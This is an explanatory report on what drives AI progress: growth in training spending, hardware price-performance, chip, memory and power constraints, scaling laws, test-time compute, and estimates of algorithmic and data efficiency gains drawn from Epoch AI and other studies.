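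Progress was uneven. The amount of computing a dollar bought grew only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A longer comparison suggests that the trend had not stalled in mid-2024, although it would have looked that way at the time. Nvidia's GB300, sold from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but does about 200 times as much computing. That is 37 times as much computing per dollar after nine years, or growth of about 49% a year again.

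Chip prices, however, depend on profit margins as well as technology. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e gives Google about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as a GB300 gives Nvidia's customers, partly because Google designs the chip itself and pays little more than it costs to make, while Nvidia charges a high margin. If competition forced Nvidia to cut prices, price-performance would improve without any advance in engineering.

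### Most of the growth was bought

Training compute has grown much faster than hardware price-performance. If computing per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, a fixed budget buys 3.7 times as much after five years. At 1.49-fold, it buys about 7 times as much. At the fivefold yearly rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* also gives, training compute grows about 3,000-fold over the same period. Better value for money therefore explains a factor of 4 to 7, and developers got the remaining factor of several hundred by spending more.

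Cost figures agree with this. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in price-performance gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and price-performance for about one quarter.

The money went on more chips and on using them for longer. An analysis of large training runs since 2018 by Epoch AI found that the speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. In logarithms, that is roughly a quarter for speed, two fifths for the number of chips and a third for time. (Speed per chip is not the same as price-performance, because the faster chips also cost more.)

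Training time probably has the least room to grow. Chips and software keep improving during a run, so if a run would take too long, a developer does better to start later and train faster with the improved versions. Epoch AI estimates that runs stop being worthwhile at about nine months, and that frontier developers will reach that length around May 2027, though it could happen anywhere from 2025 to 2029. Training time has lately grown 1.4-fold a year. If it stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, at a higher cost.

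### One curve, two forecasts

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated how much computing was used to train well-known AI systems. The amount grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that trained for under a week on two graphics cards, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It doubled every 3.4 months, while a doubling every two years would have given only a sevenfold increase. OpenAI later added older systems and found that their computing had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022) attributes the faster growth after 2012 to AlexNet's success, which drew researchers to methods that need a lot of computing.

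OpenAI wrote that the main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It saw no reason to be confident that the trend would stop soon, since the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It concluded that people should prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities". Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for five years.

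*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated how long companies and the US government could afford the growth in compute for the largest AI experiments. That compute was growing tenfold a year, while computing became ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. He assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of national income. On these assumptions, companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6.

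Carey still thought the trend mattered. On a middling estimate of the brain's computing power, 3.5 more years of the trend would allow an experiment to use as much computing as a brain does in its first eighteen years. On Moravec's much lower estimate, AlphaGo Zero had already passed that point. It could play only Go, which suggests either that Moravec's estimate was too low or that a program needs more computing than a brain does to learn what a child learns.

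Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could be a reason to expect slower progress. If the improvement people had already seen in AI between 2012 and 2018 had taken 300,000 times more computing, each extra unit of computing had achieved less than they thought. The growth in computing also couldn't last, because it came from rising budgets. If budgets had stopped rising in 2018 and chips had improved 49% a year, the next 300,000-fold increase would have taken about 32 years, compared with a little over five for the previous one.

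The two sides agreed about the hardware trend. They disagreed about two things that no one could determine from that trend: how long companies would keep raising their budgets, and whether past progress in AI had been large or small for the computing it used.

### How it turned out

The compute used in the largest training runs stopped doubling every 3.4 months almost as soon as OpenAI published that trend. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that it less than doubled over the next three years, when OpenAI's trend implied about ten doublings. Growth then resumed at a slower rate, as language models overtook game-playing programs. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 3,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero used in 2017. At OpenAI's rate, it would have used more than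 100 million times as much.

Carey was right that the trend could not last, but it ended before companies ran out of money. If it had continued, a single experiment would cost over $5 trillion today by his figures. A frontier run actually costs about $500 million, a fortieth of what he thought a company could afford. But individual companies' total spending is now on the scale he had in mind. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total covers many experiments and the cost of serving customers as well as the largest runs.

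AI did not slow down, even though computing grew much more slowly than OpenAI had projected. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of ability, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. This rapid progress despite slower growth in computing counts against any forecast that ties AI closely to training compute, including a pessimistic one. OpenAI's advice to prepare for very different systems looks sound in hindsight, though its projection was wrong. Garfinkel's main warning, about what happens when budgets stop growing, remains untested because budgets are still growing.

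### Chips, memory and power in 2026

Chip supply is now a constraint, as well as money. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, whose *AI chips* describes demand as still greater than supply. Epoch AI also found that the leading AI supercomputers have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. One of them, xAI's Colossus, could repeat the two-week training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in under two hours. But training compute is growing twice as fast as the supply of new chips. Longer runs cover part of the gap, but the largest runs also have to use a growing share of the world's chips, which cannot continue indefinitely.

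Memory has become scarce as well as slow to improve. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers, citing demand from AI data centres. Memory matters most when a trained model is answering, because the chip has to fetch the model's numbers repeatedly. Hardware has improved more at this task than the doubling times suggest. Epoch AI also rates chips by how well they run AI agents, taking into account memory and the links between chips. On that measure the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone, so a forecast based only on arithmetic would have underestimated how much AI people could use.

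Electricity is harder to add quickly. Chips do more computation per unit of energy each year, as Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. But if training compute grows fivefold a year, runs get 1.4 times longer and chips get 1.4 times more efficient, the power needed during the largest run still grows about 2.5-fold a year, or more than sixfold in two years. The largest data centres already approach a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and Epoch AI finds that one of that size takes about two years to build.

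Epoch AI nevertheless expects the main trends to continue through 2030, though the building plans it lists suggest somewhat slower growth at any single site. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That is growth of a little over twofold a year. To keep training compute growing fivefold a year, developers would have to spread a single run over several sites or get more out of each chip.

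## How much better do results get with ten times more computing power?

Forecasting AI progress from the hardware trend also requires knowing how much results improve with more computing power. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimated this in five fields by comparing decades of performance records with the computing power used to achieve them.

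### Five fields

They started from a production function, the formula that economists use to relate inputs to output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵅ × *K*ᵝ × *IT*ᵞ

*Y* is performance, *L* is labour, *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings, *IT* is computing power, and *A* is everything else, including better algorithms. An exponent below 1 means that each extra unit of an input adds less than the one before. Labour and ordinary capital grew very little compared with computing power, so Thompson and colleagues left them in the unexplained remainder and examined how performance rose with computing power alone.

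| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error of three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | One third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% |
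| Oil exploration | BP's drilling success rate | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% |

An Elo rating measures playing strength from game results, and the chess data run from 1957 to 2019. The forecasts, from the US weather agency NOAA, are of each day's highest and lowest temperatures. Protein-folding programs predict a protein's three-dimensional shape, and a contest called CASP scores how closely their predictions match the real shape. The oil figure is the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that were not dry, corrected for drillers using up the easy sites first.

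In all five fields, exponential growth in computing bought roughly linear improvement, which is the fixed-step relationship again.

In chess, ten times more computing adds 242 Elo points. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it adds about 73 points. If computing doubled every two years, programs would gain about 36 points a year. They gained 37.6 a year on average, while their computing grew 38% a year.

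Weather forecasts improve more slowly. The error of NOAA's three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing cuts the error by a third of a degree, so cutting it by another full degree requires 1,000 times the computing. That would take 20 years if computing doubled every two years, or about 17 years at NOAA's growth rate of 51% a year.

Each step takes so much computing because of how these programs work. If each player has ten possible moves, a chess program that looks four moves ahead must evaluate 10,000 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead must evaluate a million. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the blocks' length, width and height takes eight times the computing.

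Whether such progress counts as slow depends partly on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, because every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A gain of 242 points multiplies the odds by about four, so the stronger program should score about 80% in a match against the weaker one. The improvement in chess programs looks exponential when measured in odds instead of ratings.

Thompson and colleagues also estimated γ, the exponent for computing, and found values between 0.02 and 0.11. At about 0.04, the value for three-day weather forecasts, ten times the computing reduces the error by 8%. Estimates for ordinary capital in national economies run from 0.25 to 0.4, so a given percentage increase in computing improves results much less than the same increase in capital raises output. Computing mattered so much because the amount of it grew so fast. Moore's law limited the cost of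 that growth, but if hardware stops getting cheaper, each further tenfold increase in computing will cost ten times as much. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow for this reason.

### How much of the credit belongs to computing?

Thompson and colleagues say that computing explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields. Those percentages measure how closely the data points follow a line. Two series that both rise for decades will follow a line fairly well whether or not one causes the other, as chess ratings and postage stamp prices probably would.

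One check is to compare the *changes* from one data point to the next. When Thompson and colleagues did this, the gain in chess fell from 242 points to 93, and computing explained only 3% of the variation. The gain in oil exploration halved to 22 percentage points. In weather, the effect was clear only for three-day forecasts and couldn't be distinguished from noise for four to seven days. The gain in Go held up better, at 209 points, though computing explained only 24% of the variation. In protein folding the gain rose slightly, from 6.7 to 7.5 points, but that result rests on only four changes. Thompson and colleagues call this an especially demanding test, because programmers need time to make use of new hardware. That is fair, and much of the difference between one chess program and the next is noise anyway. The test does show that, outside the tiny protein sample, these records alone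 can't support figures as high as 94%, but it doesn't show that computing was unimportant.

Thompson and colleagues' better argument for cause and effect comes from experiments within each field. NOAA, for example, can let a calculation that has to finish in an hour run for two, to see what a computer twice as fast would achieve. The computers' owners have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, which they would hardly have done if the machines made no difference. This is good evidence that computing helps, but it doesn't show how much of the historical gain came from hardware, because programs improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues count the algorithms needed to use the extra computing as part of computing's contribution, even though they cite a finding that a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 personal computer.

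The 6.7-point figure for proteins comes from comparing programs by different teams, including both versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which also depended on large collections of protein data. Another group, Rosetta@home, kept its method the same and gave it more computing. On the hardest proteins, the kind behind the 6.7-point figure, ten times the computing raised the score by 3% according to the paper's text, but by 0.3 points according to its table of results. Both are much less than 6.7 points. Rosetta@home may have gained less because its method made worse use of computing than AlphaFold's, but in that case AlphaFold's method deserves much of the credit for the larger gain.

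Two of the five results also rest on very little data. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and could work out the computing for only five programs. They had planned to study four oil companies but were left with only BP, because ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points and Chevron's recorded success rate jumped implausibly between 0 and 100% from one year to the next. BP's computing grew 70% a year, which by their estimate raised its success rate by about 10 percentage points a year, while harder drilling lowered it by 14. Together, these estimates imply that BP's success rate fell by about 80 points in two decades, which is hard to believe. The calculation probably cannot separate the effect of more computing from the effect of harder drilling.

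Hanson's complaint about Moravec's examples also applies here, since people already knew that weather simulation and chess were limited by computing power. The fixed-step pattern still looks sound for such fields, because it follows from how the programs work. But it is safer to treat the step size as an upper estimate of what hardware alone would bring.

### Scaling laws for language models

Language model researchers can run a cleaner test by training many models with the same method and varying only the scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did this and measured each model's loss, its error in predicting the next word of a text. The loss fell smoothly in proportion to computing raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the computing therefore multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89, which is the 11% reduction mentioned earlier. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million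 times the computing.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It beat an earlier DeepMind model four times its size that had used about as much computing. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula, in which *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens:

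loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 / *D*⁰·²⁸

More computing power cannot reduce the first term, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. For Chinchilla, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so a developer with ten times as much can multiply each by 3.16. The loss then falls by 4%, to about 1.86. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.81. Each tenfold increase reduces the loss by less than the one before, so progress on this measure is slower than the fixed-step pattern.

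*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls these training laws "well-understood". They are very useful for choosing a model's size before an expensive training run. But a fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.86 means only that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next word rises from 14.4% to 15.5%, which isn't enough to tell whether the model has learned a particular task, such as checking a contract.

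One reason is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. A model could become much better at algebra without noticeably changing the average, because little of the text is algebra. Another reason is that many tasks require many correct steps in a row. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the task 8% of the time, and at 99%, 61%. Steady improvement on individual steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability when only completed tasks are counted.

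Test scores can stay low until training compute passes a threshold. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the format. Above that level, scores rose about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computing. On a set of hard mathematics problems, they rose about 17 points for the same increase, with much more scatter. The weaker models' scores alone would have given no reason to expect either the threshold or the rate of improvement above it. The gains also partly reflect better methods, because newer models outperformed older ones on both tests.

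### The same recipe with more computing

Epoch AI's combined index avoids some of the problems of single tests. It rates models' ability and tests' difficulty on one scale, and a model should score about 50% on a test with the same rating. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 is at 150.

The fairest comparison is between models that differ only in size. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with the same algorithms and data, so computing grew in proportion to size. In Epoch AI's table, Llama 2 scores 98 with 7 billion parameters and 114 with 70 billion, a gain of 15 points before rounding. Llama 3.1 gained 10 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only 3.5 between 70 and 405 billion, which took nearly six times the computing. The returns may be shrinking, though most of these scores are uncertain by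 several points.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the index, assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute raises ability by the same amount. The paper's average for that gain over three generations of Llama is about 9 points when converted to the index's scale, with estimates from 7 to 11.

If OpenAI's models gain as much from extra computing power as Llama models do, larger training runs explain at most about a quarter of the improvement from GPT-4 to o3. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and o3 scored 147 in April 2025, a gain of 21 points. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), o3 took less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. At 9 points per tenfold increase, tripling the compute adds about 4 points, or a fifth of the gain. At 11 points per tenfold increase, it adds about a quarter.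 The rest must then come from better methods, better data and longer reasoning.

A forecast based on the most compute-intensive models could have been right, even though most of the leading models used far less computing power than it assumed. The computing power used by the most compute-intensive models grew fivefold a year. At 9 points per tenfold increase, that predicts a gain of about 6 points a year, which matches the improvement in models without reasoning.

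As with chess, the gains look larger on a different scale. METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that each equal increase in ability multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. By its formula, the ability gained from ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about four times longer. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, compared time horizons with training compute directly and got a factor of five. It did not adjust for better algorithms, so five is probably too high for the effect of compute alone.

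### Why GPT-5 needed less

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was a very large model that disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. Six months later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor.

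Developers divide computing between pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, in which it practises giving good answers. Since 2024, post-training has included rewarding the model for reasoning its way to correct answers. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training. The new methods made post-training so effective that a developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training, though Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate from limited data. In its illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needed $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

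Chip supply mattered too. One estimate put OpenAI's stock at about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. By the same estimate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which the old trend implied for GPT-5, would have occupied around half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Its spending on computing for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so OpenAI used less computing for the final training run but more for finding better methods.

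GPT-5 is therefore strong evidence against predicting a model's ability from its training compute alone, but it doesn't show that larger runs had stopped helping. The saving was also temporary, because post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months from a small base. Once it is as large as pre-training compute, tripling it greatly increases the total. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that some studies of reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind these methods, have also found that gains shrink or level off as compute increases.

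Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and it probably did. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Total compute also depends on how long the run lasted. Astra scores 166 on the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning, but nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

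### More computing for each answer

A developer can also spend more computing after training, while the model is answering, which is called test-time compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes three ways to use it: the model can produce several answers independently, improve one answer in stages, or adjust how long it reasons about each question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small models can outperform larger ones on difficult reasoning tasks when test-time compute is divided well, but that the gains depend on the task and the method.

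The gain from ten times more computing power depends heavily on how good the model already is. Suppose the model uses the extra power to try a problem ten times, and a reliable test, such as a proof checker, picks out any correct answer. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of the ten succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

| Chance of success with one attempt | With ten attempts |
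|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 90% | Almost 100% |

Ten times more computing power thus gains 1, 55 or 10 points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same pattern, with the largest gains for models that are competent but not yet near the top. It concludes that no single scaling exponent for test-time compute fits every task.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 models that reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the computation used per question before levelling off. It levelled off below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question on easier mathematics tests, but kept rising for much longer on competition mathematics and difficult science questions. Extra computation did not help when a problem was too hard for a model.

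Without a reliable checker, more attempts can make results worse. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that accuracy can fall when a model repeats the same mistakes or abandons a correct answer. This limits the method in fields such as law, where no program can confirm that an argument is right.

A developer pays for a training run once, but pays for test-time compute with every question. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per answer, ten billion answers take 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as a very large training run. Cheaper hardware directly lowers the cost of each answer. If a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, a company can give each answer ten times as much computing for the same money after a little under six years. Better training can reduce the computing each answer needs sooner than that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* says the model gets "more value out of less thinking time".

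## How much of the progress came from software?

Programmers kept finding better methods while chips got faster, so people credit hardware with some progress that came from software. Researchers can separate the two contributions by running old and new programs on the same machine, so that any difference in performance comes from the programs. They can also choose a result, such as a certain accuracy at recognising images, and measure how much less computing newer programs need to reach it.

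### Old and new programs on the same machine

Optimisation solvers are programs that find, for example, the cheapest schedule for an airline's crews. Companies have sold dated versions for decades, so old and new solvers can be compared on the same machine. Robert Bixby, chief executive of the solver company Gurobi, ran successive versions on 1,892 real problems. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, plotted his results by release date and found that speed on fixed hardware had doubled every 13 months for 21 years. That compounds to a nearly 700,000-fold speedup, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law. Bixby had a product to sell, but his test stopped every search after 30,000 seconds, about eight hours, which made the oldest solvers look faster than they were and so understated the gains.

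A later comparison found slower progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) summarises work by Thorsten Koch and others on solvers from about 2001 and 2020. Better software made solvers 9 times faster on linear problems and 50 times faster on problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, while better hardware made them another 20 times faster. The software figures probably understate the improvement, because nobody can calculate a speed-up for a problem that the old solver never finished. In one recent benchmark, 62% of the problems went from taking over 24 hours to 104 seconds on average.

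Johannes Fichte and his colleagues revived twenty-year-old computers to test SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. Software had therefore helped about as much as hardware over those two decades.

The gap is larger in chess. A 2020 forum post, *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated that the modern program Stockfish would play at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer with a 100-megahertz 486 processor. Such a machine ran at no more than about 100 MIPS, while Moravec had rated Deep Blue as equivalent to 3 million MIPS.

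Katja Grace reviewed six fields in 2013, including chess, Go, factoring and physics simulation. She concluded that software gains had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains. Hernandez and Brown point out how much judgement this took. For chess and Go, she credited software with whatever improvement Moore's law did not explain. Grace called her estimates optimistic, since people notice the fields that improve fast. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson later surveyed more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems with a million items, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware, while many had hardly improved. Software can therefore improve as fast as hardware, but forecasters can't assume it will in any particular field.

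### The same AI result with less computing

To measure software progress in AI, Hernandez and Brown trained later image-recognition networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet had, while Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much arithmetic per pass. The measured gain would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's makers had stopped training after 62 of its 90 passes, when it had reached nearly its full accuracy.

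Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law like the one for Chinchilla, except that each parameter and each word of training text could count for more every year. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months, so it fell about threefold a year. Growth in computing still contributed more to progress than better algorithms did.

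This method assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author also worked on that study, calls the assumption "clearly false". The developers with the best methods often have the most computing too, so the fit can fail to separate the two advantages. One critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

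*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of sixfold a year for gains from software. It uses the Llama comparisons to work out how much ability extra computing buys, then credits software with the rest of the improvement in leading models. The estimate depends heavily on which Llama generation one uses. The first two give about fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, because its larger versions gained less from extra computing and the method therefore credits more of the improvement to software. Allowing for statistical error, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold.

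The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published the highest estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For a range of scores on a combined index of tests, the study tracked the least computing that any model had needed to reach each score between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or about 60-fold on a weighted average. Results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which a commenter on the paper took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The study's author did not rely on the method alone either, and expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

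These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues count only pre-training, while MIRI's figures also include post-training, which improved rapidly after 2023. MIRI also measures how little compute a developer needs to match a result that another developer has already reached. Matching a result is easier than reaching it first, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Developers may also have trained newer models for the tests, and many of these models use more compute for each answer, which a comparison of training compute misses.

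The catch-up rate is therefore too high for predicting the most capable models. Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

### Better data

A tenfold gain every year from new algorithms alone is hard to believe. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. At that rate, the newer model's software would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar.

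*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most of the gain came from better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by training small models with combinations of published designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers had trained a program to pick out the text that would help a model most. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text cut the computing needed for a given test score 12-fold, and the newer design cut it 3.7-fold.

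The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold, so the two improvements evidently overlap. Patel and Han's largest runs used about a ten-millionth of the computing of today's largest. They also warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can learn from nearly everything, and that much of the work on model design went into making larger runs possible.

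According to a 2026 forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The post suggests that cheaper hardware might account for only a factor of 6, with the rest coming from better learning algorithms (a factor of 5), code that uses the chips better (2.5) and better data (8). These factors, which multiply to 600, are guesses, but reasonable ones.

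The same kind of breakdown works for the largest models. The following shares of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, come from combining Epoch AI's figures for yearly growth in spending (3.5-fold) and price-performance (1.49-fold) with different estimates of software progress.

| Yearly software gain | Software | Higher spending | Better price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (Patel and Han) | 21% | 60% | 19% |
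| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 40% | 46% | 14% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's guess) | 58% | 32% | 10% |

The three estimates differ on whether software or spending contributed more. In all of them, better value from chips contributed the least, at a fifth of the growth or less. But the calculation assumes that a software improvement is worth the same on a small computer as on a large one.

### Removing one innovation at a time

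In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption. They started with a small modern transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most parts made little difference, and no single part doubled efficiency. For example, a newer way of encoding word order reduced the computing needed by a factor of 1.44, and moving the step that rescales the network's signals reduced it by a factor of 1.87.

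The parts contributed even less in combination. Multiplying the separate gains from four of them predicts a 3.55-fold improvement, but reverting all four at once showed an improvement of only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car may run worse than a Model T did because the old engine doesn't fit the other parts, and this kind of test attributes the whole loss to the engine.

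Small improvements of this kind could not add up to the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for 2012 to 2023. So Gundlach and colleagues trained models of many sizes to see whether some innovations matter more at larger scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. If *C* is training compute, the part of the loss that a better model could remove fell in proportion to:

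- *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷ for the LSTM
- *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁹³ for the transformer

To match an LSTM that uses computing *C*, a transformer therefore needs an amount proportional to *C* to the power 0.067/0.093, or *C*⁰·⁷². The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two amounts, which grows in proportion to *C*⁰·²⁸ and so nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's computing. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extending the lines to the computing of a notable model in 2023 gives an early transformer a 352-fold advantage.

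Chinchilla's correction to model size also helped more at larger scales, because the old rule's error grew with the compute budget. By 2023 the correction contributed a factor of 3.7. All the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted contributed another factor of 2.6. The total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, software might have improved 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives.

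The totals are uncertain because the largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured small-scale results fixed, gives totals from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much stronger, at least within the range tested.

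### Why the two are hard to separate

The experiments cannot settle how much of the credit belongs to software, because the answer depends on the order in which one imagines the changes. If developers had adopted the transformer while their computers were still small and bought bigger ones later, software would get credit for roughly an eightfold gain, and the rest would look like an unusually good return on hardware. If they had bought the bigger computers first, software would get credit for about a 350-fold gain, even though they would have ended up with the same model on the same machine.

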